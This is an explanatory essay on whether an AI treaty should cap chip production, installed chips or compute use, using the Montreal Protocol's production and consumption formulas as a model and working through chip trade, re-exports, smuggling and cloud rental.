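# Chip production, installed chips or compute use as the quantity an AI treaty limits

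## The three quantities a treaty could limit

To train a large AI model, a company links thousands of AI chips (processors built for large matrix calculations) and runs them together for weeks or months. It then needs more chips to answer users' requests. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips, and unlike software, chips take up space and draw power. Some researchers have therefore proposed that states restrain AI by agreeing on how much computing power anyone may build up or use.

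Negotiators of an AI treaty must choose the stage at which to set a limit. They could cap the chips that factories make each year, the chips installed at a given time, or the computation people perform on them. Diplomats faced a similar choice in the 1980s over ozone-depleting chemicals. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited annual production and a calculated figure called consumption, but not the chemicals already in refrigerators and foam.

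States could also limit things other than hardware. When the heads of several AI companies called for "pacing" in September 2026, the industry had no agreed standard for what to measure. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list three candidates, which are the capabilities of models, the allocation of computing power, and the division of a company's resources between serving current models and developing new ones. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, notes that OpenAI offers perplexity as a yardstick and judges that the plan amounts to no limit at all. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Another option is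 to limit time. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These measures have a drawback for a treaty between rivals. A government can count chips before anyone trains a model on them, but nobody can measure a model's perplexity until the model has been trained. A foreign government would then have to trust the developer's test or obtain the model and repeat it.

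### One chip, from wafer to training run

The Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is a useful example because the field still uses it as a unit of measure. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the chip's circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. Each H100 circuit, or die, covers about 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for roughly sixty, some of which fail. TSMC cuts the wafer apart and then, in a step called advanced packaging, joins each good die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory to make the working unit that Nvidia sells. A server maker typically mounts eight units in one machine, and a data-centre operator connects the machines to power, cooling and one another.

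Compute use is the number of operations that chips perform. In 2024 Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on as many as 16,000 H100s. The run took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, or roughly 2.4 × 10^21 per chip.

An inspector could take a reading at several places along this path:

- Annual production is a factory figure. The inspector counts wafers, good dies or packaged units over a year, and the three counts will not match, since dies fail and good ones may wait for memory.
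- The installed stock is a data-centre figure, true on a particular day. Chips in warehouses and shipping crates have left the production count and have not yet entered this one, so negotiators must decide where they belong.
- Compute use is a record of activity. It depends on how many chips ran, for how long and how hard, and the chip itself looks the same before and after.

The country that houses a chip may also differ from the country that uses it. Chinese companies have rented computing power in data centres outside China, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A national cap on installed chips would count those chips toward the host country's limit, while a cap on compute use could count their use toward the limit of the customer's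 country, if someone knew who the customer was.

### How production, stock and use fit together

Production is a flow, an amount per period. The installed base is a stock, an amount that exists at a moment. A simple identity links them. Let

- S(t) denote the stock of installed chips at the start of year t,
- A(t) denote additions, the chips that enter service during the year,
- R(t) denote retirements, the chips that fail or that owners switch off because running them no longer pays.

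Then

S(t+1) = S(t) + A(t) − R(t)

If the world starts a year with 10 million installed chips, adds 5 million and retires 1 million, it ends the year with 14 million (these figures are invented). If every factory had stopped on the first day and there were no spare chips in storage, it would still have ended the year with 9 million. A single country's additions depend on trade as well as local factories, a problem that the Montreal Protocol's consumption formula addressed.

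Counting chips works badly because a new chip may perform as much computation as several old ones. Four units of measurement account for this difference.

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations a computer performs in a job, and the Llama run above took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs per second. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s.

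US export controls measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length is meant to keep the TPP the same at 8 bits, where the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

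The H100-equivalent is a unit that measures any collection of AI chips by the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same computing speed as an H100, but it has far more memory and serves large models faster.

With these units the stock leads to compute use:

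operations performed = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. For large training runs, 40% is a reasonable estimate. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days therefore perform about 10^25 FLOP (10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds), which would take a single H100 about 800 years.

Chip production, installed chips and compute use are linked. This year's production raises next year's stock of installed chips, and that stock caps compute use. A limit at one stage constrains the later ones, but loosely and after a delay. For example, owners who lose access to new chips can use their existing ones more heavily.

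### What the agreement is for

Which quantity to limit depends on what the Parties, the states bound by the agreement, want to prevent.

Negotiators may want to stop particular training runs because they think a model above a certain scale is too dangerous to create. The natural quantity to limit is then the compute used in each run. If a treaty banned runs above 10^26 FLOP, for example, an owner of 100,000 H100s would have enough chips to finish a banned run in about a month. To make such a run impossible even in a year by capping installed chips, negotiators would have to hold each owner to about 8,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than a popular chatbot needs to answer its users. Even that cap would fail if several owners pooled their chips. A limit on the run itself leaves the chips free for everything else. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of this type at 10^25 FLOP, though a developer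 who crosses it takes on extra duties and faces no ban.

A second possible aim is to slow the growth of the world's total computing power. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave one reason for concern, which is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Copies of an AI system that write code and run experiments all day occupy many chips, even if no single training run crosses a threshold. Limiting production is the obvious way to pursue this aim. In the invented world above, the stock grew by 40% in a year. If the Parties had halved production to 2.5 million chips, and additions had fallen with it, the stock would have grown by 15%. A ban on the largest runs would have left all 14 million chips in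 service and available for any number of smaller jobs.

The Parties may instead care most about breakout, in which one of them rushes to do what the agreement forbids before the others can respond. If the forbidden act is a run of 10^27 FLOP, a Party with a million H100-equivalents needs about a month, and a Party with 100,000 needs about ten months. A limit on compute use does not lengthen that time, because a Party in breakout has stopped obeying the limit and still has its chips. The time depends on the installed stock, including hidden capacity, meaning chips that the Party never declared. Production also matters if breakout would take years, since a state with its own chip factories can add to its stock in the meantime.

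Real negotiators would probably want some of each. But the examples show that a proposal can be sound for one purpose and nearly useless for another, and advocates of hardware limits do not always say which purpose they have in mind.

### Four tests

A quantity is workable as a treaty limit if people can count it, another state can check the count, and limiting it limits the danger without stopping much harmless activity.

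Counting any of these quantities mostly requires defining the unit and deciding what to include. A cap of 2.5 million chips a year would allow twice as much computing power if the next generation ran twice as fast, so the cap has to be set in H100-equivalents or total processing performance (TPP). Someone must also decide whether gaming cards, spare parts and partly working servers count. A limit on compute use also has to account for the difference in work between 8-bit and 16-bit operations, and for developers who split one large job into several that look separate.

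Compute use is harder to verify than to measure. A company may know to within a few per cent how many operations its training run took, but a foreign government has only the company's word. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could combine digital records with site visits, where they would examine hardware and question employees. An unapproved training run would then be about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in view of a controller. That seems plausible for a data centre that inspectors can enter, but much less so for one that nobody has declared. Leicht and Singer are more cautious, and Singer describes the science of verification as nascent, with no clear view yet of what is technically possible. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic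 and the executive who proposed pacing, concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

Whether a hardware limit restrains the danger depends on how closely capability tracks computing power. More computing power has generally produced better models, but better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. A fixed limit on chips or FLOP therefore becomes less restrictive over time, and the Parties would have to tighten it to hold capability at the same level.

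Limits on the three quantities would differ greatly in how much harmless activity they restrict. The same chips are used to train frontier models, screen candidate drugs and answer homework questions. A cap on production or installed chips would affect all of these uses, whereas a threshold on single training runs would affect only a few large developers. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a related objection by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, to Amodei's proposals for risk assessments and audits. Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb such fixed costs but the many firms that build small custom models cannot. A high enough compute threshold would meet that objection by exempting small models entirely. But VandeHei and Allen also note safety advocates' long-standing worry that people can download small models, alter them and run them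 with few guardrails. No threshold can therefore spare all harmless work and still catch all dangerous work.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No international agreement in force in early December 2026 limits chip production, installed chips or compute use. American export rules come closest, but they restrict only China's access to chips and cap no total. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, in remarks carried by AsiaOne, that the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how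 this will work. Britain wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, and none sets a figure for chips or computation. American AI companies signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves at the White House on 29 September, and VandeHei and Allen found no new law since. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposes principles for legislation. According to VandeHei and Allen, these include government power to block training and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international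 standards for discussion before the summit opens.

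## Production and consumption in the Montreal Protocol

Unlike the AI proposals of 2026, the Montreal Protocol sets numerical limits. It caps the amount of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that its Parties produce and consume each year. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents because the chemicals are stable and non-toxic. That stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 and have tightened it several times since. Article 1 defines production and consumption, and Article 3 sets out how to calculate them.

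### The definitions

A *controlled substance* is a chemical on one of the treaty's lists, alone or in a mixture. The original list had five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The definition excludes any substance inside a manufactured product, unless the product is a container for carrying or storing it.

The 1987 text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* (the Secretariat is the UN office that serves the treaty), defines *production* as the amount produced minus only the amount destroyed by an approved process. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 added a deduction for feedstock, meaning a substance used up entirely in making other chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's current *Article 1* keeps that deduction and does not count recycled material as production.

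Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes, destroys 5 and turns 30 into other chemicals. Its production is 95 tonnes under the 1987 definition and 65 under the amended one. The added deduction made sense in 1990, when the Parties were adding carbon tetrachloride to the controlled list. Factories made much of it as raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12, so without the deduction a Party would have counted both the raw material and the CFCs made from it.

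The deduction also rested on the assumption that very little feedstock escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exclusion to an assumed emission rate of 0.5% of the amount produced. They now project 3.6% for the rest of the century if nothing changes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Emissions at that rate could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, so what seemed like a minor accounting adjustment in 1990 is now a substantial gap in the treaty. The Parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

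One tonne of halon 1301 does far more damage to the ozone layer than one tonne of CFC-11, so Article 3 requires each Party to multiply the tonnage of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, a weight measured relative to CFC-11. The sum of these weighted tonnages within a group of substances is the Party's *calculated level* for that group. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 has a calculated production of 140 weighted tonnes (100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8). The country may make less of one and more of the other if the sum stays under its cap, but it may not offset CFCs against halons, because they are in separate groups with separate caps.

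*Consumption* is a formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The term "consumption" is misleading because the formula measures new supply reaching a country, not how much is used. If an importer buys 20 tonnes of refrigerant and locks it in a warehouse, the country's consumption for that year rises by 20 tonnes. Consumption does not change when a repair firm fills air conditioners with that refrigerant two years later.

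### A worked example

Norland, Sudland and Midland are invented countries, all of them Parties. In this example, a unit is a thousand weighted tonnes of CFCs. Norland makes CFCs and exports some of its output, 30 units to Sudland and 10 to Midland. Midland also makes CFCs and exports 15 units to Sudland, which makes none and imports what it needs.

| Country | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption |
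|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Sudland | 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Midland | 50 | 10 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 55 | 55 | 150 |

Total consumption equals total production, and this is no accident of the numbers. If P, M and X stand for production, imports and exports, adding the formula over all Parties gives

total consumption = total P + total M − total X

Every export from one Party is an import into another, so total M equals total X and the two cancel. This holds only if the records are complete and the Parties trade only with each other. If Sudland's customs officers miss an incoming shipment of 5 units, its recorded consumption falls to 40 and the recorded total to 145, though the factories still made 150. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January causes a similar mismatch, which reverses the following year.

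The identity implies that if every country has joined and reports honestly, a 50% cut in production lowers the world total by the same amount as a 50% cut in consumption. The two cuts differ in which countries' factories produce less and which countries' users receive less.

### Exports to countries outside the treaty

If Sudland has not joined, Norland and Midland still subtract their exports to it, so their consumption stays at 60 and 45. The Parties' total consumption is then 105, although they produced 150, because the other 45 units went to a country with no obligations.

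A single sentence in both the 1987 and current texts of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* deals with this. From 1 January 1993, a Party may not subtract exports to non-Parties when it calculates its consumption. Norland can subtract only the 10 units it sends to Midland, so its consumption becomes 90, and Midland's becomes 60. The total is 150 again, because the missing units now count towards the consumption of the countries that exported them.

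This makes some customers less valuable to an exporter. Suppose Norland must hold its consumption at its 1986 level of 60, a figure calculated when it could still subtract all its exports. If it keeps selling 30 units to Sudland, those units use up half its allowance and leave only 30 for its own refrigerator makers. Exports to Midland don't use up any of the allowance. Norland's government therefore has a reason to stop selling to Sudland or to press it to join, and Sudland has a reason to join before its suppliers stop selling to it. Importers had the five years between signature and the starting date to join.

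It is hard to say how much this rule achieved by itself. The 1990 amendment also banned exports of the original substances to non-Parties from the same date, and it set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the changeover. More than 100 countries had ratified within six years of the start of negotiations, but they had several reasons for doing so.

### Substances inside products

Under the Montreal Protocol, CFC-12 in a steel cylinder is a controlled substance, but CFC-12 sealed into a refrigerator's cooling circuit is not, because the refrigerator is a manufactured product. The Parties later settled unclear cases by whether the substance must be transferred to other equipment before use. If it must, the container is only packaging and its contents count. The contents of a spray can do not count, because they are used by spraying them directly from the can.

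The exclusion prevents double counting. If Midland puts 5 units of CFC into refrigerators and sells the refrigerators to Sudland, those 5 units already count toward Midland's consumption because Midland made or imported them. Counting them at Sudland's border instead would require deducting them from Midland's consumption, and customs officers would have to work out how many grams of refrigerant each model holds.

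The drawback is that consumption does not show where the chemicals end up. Sudland could import all its refrigerators and report no consumption, while Midland would have to count the CFCs in the refrigerators it exports against its own cap. No Party would have counted the CFCs in a refrigerator from a non-Party, so a separate article provides for bans on importing such products. An agreement on AI chips would face the same choice, because many chips cross borders already mounted in servers.

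### Why the treaty caps both

Governments had argued for years over what to limit. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. In 1980 the European Community (EC) instead froze its factories' capacity to make the two main CFCs and asked for a modest cut in spray-can use. Each then proposed to the world roughly what it had done at home. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland suggested a worldwide ban on non-essential spray cans, arguing that substitutes had proved practical and affordable. The EC preferred a cap on production capacity. It still did when formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986, according to a Central College essay, *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019).

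Capacity is the most a factory could produce, whether or not it produces that much. European firms had plenty of spare capacity, so a freeze on capacity left them room to grow. A firm that could make 100 tonnes and was making 65 could have raised its output by more than half without breaking the rule, while a rival whose plants were already full could not have grown at all. The spray-can ban was just as convenient for the Americans, who would have had little left to give up. It would also have cut emissions only once, and growth in refrigeration, foams and solvents could then have offset the cut. The two sides had not reached agreement by 1985, when they signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for research and cooperation that set no limits.

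Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, writes that European producers wanted above all to keep their dominant position in the market and put off the cost of switching to other chemicals. He reports that company executives sat on official delegations and that the Americans came across an EC negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Richard Benedick, who later wrote the best-known history of the talks, led the American delegation, so this is one side's account. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, names DuPont, the American market leader, as well as Britain's ICI, among the firms that helped shape their governments' positions.

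During the 1987 sessions, the dispute shifted from capacity to whether to limit actual production or a figure adjusted for trade. The EC favoured production. It argued, reasonably, that a few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so a government could audit them far more easily than it could track every shipment. The EC also had a commercial interest, because Europe was the main exporter. The United States used most of the CFCs it made and wanted a limit that accounted for imports and exports.

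Suppose the Parties in the invented example halve production and limit nothing else, so that Norland may make 50 units and Midland 25. Norland's own users want 60, so if its factories serve them first, Sudland loses its main supplier. Sudland has no cap to obey, but no supply is reserved for it either, and its best course may be to stay outside the treaty and build a factory. Midland's producers would be willing to sell to Sudland, but every unit they sent there would leave one fewer for their customers at home. Norland would still make two-thirds of the world's output.

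If they instead halve only consumption, Norland's falls to 30 and the other two countries' to 22.5 each. Norland's users then have to cut back by the same proportion as Sudland's, and factories in Norland and Midland can compete for Sudland's orders, because an exported unit does not count against the exporter. This suits importers and would-be exporters, but it does not limit factory output directly. Before 1993 a producer could have made as much as it liked for countries outside the treaty, and even after that date the consumption limit would have depended on accurate customs records.

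With caps on both production and consumption, Norland makes 50 units and uses 30, which leaves 20 to export. Midland makes 25 and uses 22.5, which leaves 2.5. Together they can supply the 22.5 that Sudland's cap allows. Importers know that users in the exporting countries must cut back as well, and auditors can check output against its cap at the factory. The European exporters also gained something, because they kept their share of a shrinking total.

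The 1987 treaty froze CFC production and consumption at their 1986 levels and scheduled cuts of 20% and then 50% in both by the end of the century. Later meetings replaced these steps with a complete phase-out. The treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) lowers both caps to zero in 1996 for industrialised countries.

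The two caps do not match exactly, and the differences show who was at the table:

- A producing country could exceed its production limit by 10% of its 1986 output, and later by 15%, to meet the basic domestic needs of developing countries. Those countries had an extra ten years to comply, so their demand could rise while everyone else's fell. If the producers had had no margin to supply them, they would have had more reason to build plants of their own.
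- Members of the EC could meet their consumption limits jointly, which spared them from accounting for every drum that crossed an internal border. They could not pool production limits in the same way, though separate rules let countries transfer some production to one another.
- A country with factories already under construction or on order before the signing in September 1987 could add their output to its 1986 baseline, if its national legislation had provided for them before that year began. The Soviet Union, with its five-year plan, was the country that needed this.

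### Emissions, and what stayed in the refrigerators

The Montreal Protocol caps production and consumption, but its purpose, according to its preamble, is to control "total global emissions" of ozone-depleting substances. CFCs do no harm until they escape into the atmosphere. Negotiators nevertheless limited production because they could count it. A few dozen factories made the chemicals and kept sales records. Emissions came from hundreds of millions of spray cans, car air conditioners and sheets of foam, which no government could measure individually.

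Production is also a fair stand-in for emissions over a long enough period. Unless someone destroys them, nearly all the CFCs ever made for ordinary uses will eventually reach the air. The trouble is the delay. The ozone field uses the word *bank* for substances that sit in equipment, foam or storage and have not yet escaped. The bank follows the same kind of identity as the stock of chips in the previous section:

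bank next year = bank this year + production − emissions − destruction

Production here means output for ordinary uses, excluding feedstock. The delay between production and emission depends on the use. A spray can releases its contents within a year or two of manufacture, so a cut in production soon cuts emissions, but insulating foam may hold its gas for decades. Even a production cap of zero does not stop gas from leaking out of existing products. If a bank of a million tonnes leaks 3% of what remains each year after the last factory has closed, it releases 30,000 tonnes in the first year and about 22,000 in the eleventh, and more than half of the original million tonnes is left after twenty years.

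The treaty's definitions do little to encourage anyone to destroy the bank of CFCs in old equipment. A Party may subtract what it destroys from its production, so it can make a new tonne for each tonne it destroys, and the total does not fall. No article of the 1987 treaty obliged owners to recover the CFCs in old equipment. The Parties do approve new destruction technologies, but approval does not pay anyone to collect old refrigerators. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 they approved the steam plasma arc for concentrated sources of CFCs and two related families of chemicals.

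Estimates of what remains are uncertain because nobody kept an inventory as the bank built up. In 2020 Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated the banks of the three main CFCs with a statistical model that combined production records with atmospheric measurements. They found larger banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 than recent international assessments had suggested. If nobody collects these CFCs, leaks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years. The trade publication Cooling Post reported that the leaks would also warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By the warming factors in the Protocol's annex, that corresponds to about 1.9 million tonnes if the bank were all CFC-11, or 0.8 million if it were all CFC-12. World production in 1986 was roughly a million tonnes, so the bank that the treaty left alone amounts to something like one or two years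 of output at that rate.

Atmospheric measurements indicate that the world emitted about 45,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2020, ten years after the final deadline for ending production. Most of that probably came from banks, though illegal production had added to emissions in the preceding years. Newer estimates should appear in the full *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year. Scientists once expected banks to account for nearly all emissions of controlled substances after 2010, but Reimann and colleagues point out that this would have been true only if the assumptions about feedstock had been right.

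There were practical reasons to leave the bank of CFCs in existing equipment alone. A limit on it would have meant telling households and hospitals to scrap working refrigerators when substitutes were scarce and the science was still in dispute. Some owners also depend on their banks. Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because no effective alternative exists, and airlines have to draw on old stocks because new production has ended. A treaty that capped installed equipment would probably have attracted few signatories in 1987.

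The Parties count emissions directly for one gas, HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make certain other chemicals. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 requires them to calculate these emissions. A cap on production would be unsuitable because hardly anyone makes HFC-23 on purpose. Emissions can be calculated because the gas comes from identifiable plants, where an operator can add up what escapes from leaks, vents and destruction devices. However, reported emissions do not match atmospheric observations, and at the November 2026 meeting the Parties asked for more analysis of the gap.

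Work on the banks has started late. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the treaty's fund is now helping 127 developing countries to draw up national inventories of used or unwanted substances and to plan how to collect and dispose of them. Many of the refrigerators that held CFCs in 1987 have already been scrapped, and the CFCs that nobody recovered from them have escaped into the air.

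## Applying the consumption formula to trade in AI chips

Negotiators could apply the Montreal Protocol's consumption formula (production plus imports minus exports) to AI chips almost unchanged, with H100-equivalents in place of weighted tonnes. Most countries with AI data centres make no advanced chips, so a cap on production alone would leave them out. A consumption cap would cover them through their imports, as the Protocol's did for countries that imported their CFCs.

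### From Taiwan to the Gulf

Suppose that in one year TSMC makes 100,000 Nvidia H200s in Taiwan, using high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. It sends the finished units to a factory in Malaysia, which mounts them in servers, eight to a machine. Data centres in the United States buy servers holding 70,000 of the chips, and data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy the rest. The quantities are invented but the route is realistic. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the accounts look like this, in thousands:

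| Place | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption | Consumption if servers are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| United States | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| UAE | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The formula correctly gives Malaysia zero consumption, even though it handles every chip. Adding up imports would give 200,000, because each chip crosses two borders and is counted twice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, faced the same pass-through trade in 2025. It wrote an exception for chips going to private firms that would only develop, produce or store them, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes. Firms with headquarters or parent companies in China and other embargoed countries could not use it.

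South Korea's row is empty because memory does no arithmetic and so counts as zero in a unit based on computing speed. Yet memory is one of the parts that limit how many chips the world can make. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the Korean firm SK Hynix controls roughly 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory and had sold out through 2026. Negotiators who wanted to limit memory could give it a separate cap, as the ozone treaty does for halons. If they put memory and chips under the same cap and counted each item equally, an H200 would count once as a chip and again for each of its six memory stacks. A deduction like the one for feedstock would prevent this double counting.

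Dies could cause a similar problem. If one country makes them and another packages them, both may report production, or neither may, because each expects the other to. The formula also produces a small timing error. If 10,000 chips are still in the Malaysian factory on 31 December, Malaysia reports consumption of 10,000 chips even though it has no data centre. The error reverses when the servers containing them are exported.

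Taiwan's status is a bigger difficulty. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it may be unable to become a Party. It did join the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, which could be a model. If Taiwan stayed outside, the Parties in this example would have no production to cap, but their consumption would still be 100,000 because imports count wherever they come from. This is probably the best argument for using the formula for AI chips.

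### Chips inside servers

Read literally, the Montreal Protocol's exclusion for manufactured products would exempt chips inside servers, just as it exempts the CFCs in a refrigerator. This is because a chip can be used without taking it out of the server.

The last column of the table shows the result. Malaysia imports loose chips and exports exempt machines, so all 100,000 chips would count as Malaysian consumption. The United States and the UAE could build data centres of any size without using any of their allowances. The world total would still be correct, so an auditor who checked only the total would find nothing wrong.

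Malaysia would then need a cap large enough to cover chips for other countries' data centres, or it would have to give up the assembly business. The work would probably move to a country outside the agreement. If Taiwan were a Party and could subtract its exports to that country, the chips would not count towards any Party's consumption, and they would return to the Parties inside exempt servers. Under the Protocol's rule against subtracting exports to non-Parties, the 100,000 chips would be counted, but as consumption by Taiwan, which would not have them.

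The case for an exemption is also weaker here than it was for refrigerators, whose contents were hard for customs officers to check. A server contains a known number of chips of a known type and often sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars, so counting them costs little by comparison. American rules already cover chips inside other goods. A 25% tariff on certain AI chips, in force since January 2026, also applies to items that contain them, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Export controls issued in November 2026 apply to American chips even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign product. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters cannot rely on the usual exemption for goods with little American content.

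### Re-exports, smuggling and foreign owners

The formula works well for re-exports as long as the countries at both ends keep records. Since January 2026, H200s going from Taiwan to China have had to pass through the United States, because American regulators require a laboratory there to test each shipment first. This also lets the US government collect its 25% tariff when the chips enter the country. If 50,000 chips make the trip, the United States adds 50,000 imports and subtracts 50,000 exports, so the chips add nothing to its consumption.

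The formula can miss chips that the importing country refuses. CNAS cites reports that Chinese customs authorities told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country. If 5,000 chips left the United States and sat in a bonded warehouse in Shenzhen, the United States would subtract them from its consumption, but China would not add them to its own. Recorded world consumption would be 5,000 below production until someone settled where the chips were.

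Smuggling can make chips count toward the wrong country's consumption without changing the world total. Suppose a Malaysian distributor secretly sends 10,000 chips to China. Taiwan has recorded making them and Malaysia has recorded importing them, but nobody records the shipment to China. World consumption is still correct, but the chips count against Malaysia's cap while Chinese companies use them. This gives the Malaysian government its own reason to catch the smugglers.

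Chips that a buyer misdescribes at the factory are a worse problem. CNAS recounts how researchers discovered in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips for its Ascend 910B AI processor. A manufacturer that thinks it is making ordinary chips doesn't report the AI chips it makes, so they are missing from the production, export and import figures, and the accounts still balance. BIS tries to prevent this by presuming that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to do so when BIS has not approved the chip's designer.

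If an American cloud company owns the 30,000 chips in the UAE, the formula still assigns them to the UAE. Negotiators could instead assign chips to the country where their owner has its headquarters. Either rule works if every country follows it. If the UAE counted by location and the United States by owner, the chips would be counted twice, and if the two countries swapped rules, the chips would not be counted at all.

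The location of chips is easier to inspect than their ownership, but ownership matters more if companies build or buy abroad to escape a limit at home. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, describes concern over the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The formula would count that subsidiary's imports into the United States as American consumption. American regulators look at both location and headquarters, which can make it harder for a Chinese company to get chips abroad than in China. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, BIS considers case by case whether a Chinese company may have H200s in Shanghai, but presumes that it will refuse if the same company wants them for a data centre in Malaysia.

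### Why renting defeats the formula

Better records and agreed conventions would fix most of these problems. They would not fix renting, because no chip crosses a border.

If a Chinese developer rents 20,000 of the chips in the UAE, China's consumption does not rise and the UAE's does not fall. American export rules left the same gap. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre abroad could therefore serve customers to whom Nvidia could not ship the chips without a licence.

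A refrigerator that uses CFCs nearly always benefits the country where it is used, but a data centre produces data, which can be used in another country. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, stored at 16 bits per number, takes up about 810 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about eleven minutes. A developer can lease chips in the Gulf to train a model of that size, then copy the model home and end the lease, leaving the host country with the chips and the rent.

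Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In 2027 the American figure would be six times the Chinese one, or twelve times if Washington shut off unlicensed remote access and smuggling and withdrew licences for H200s. Assuming the American figure is the same in both cases, those three channels would supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms without the new restrictions. Of the three, a consumption account would show only the licensed H200s as imports into China.

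Rentals belong in an account of installed chips or of hours used, and the consumption formula provides neither. Negotiators could add the capacity a country rents from abroad and subtract the capacity it rents out. These adjustments would cancel in the world total, as imports and exports do, but they would distort each country's figure, because a country imports a chip once and can rent it out every year. If the UAE imports 20,000 chips and rents them to a Chinese firm for four years, its account gains 20,000 chips from the import and loses 80,000 from the rentals.

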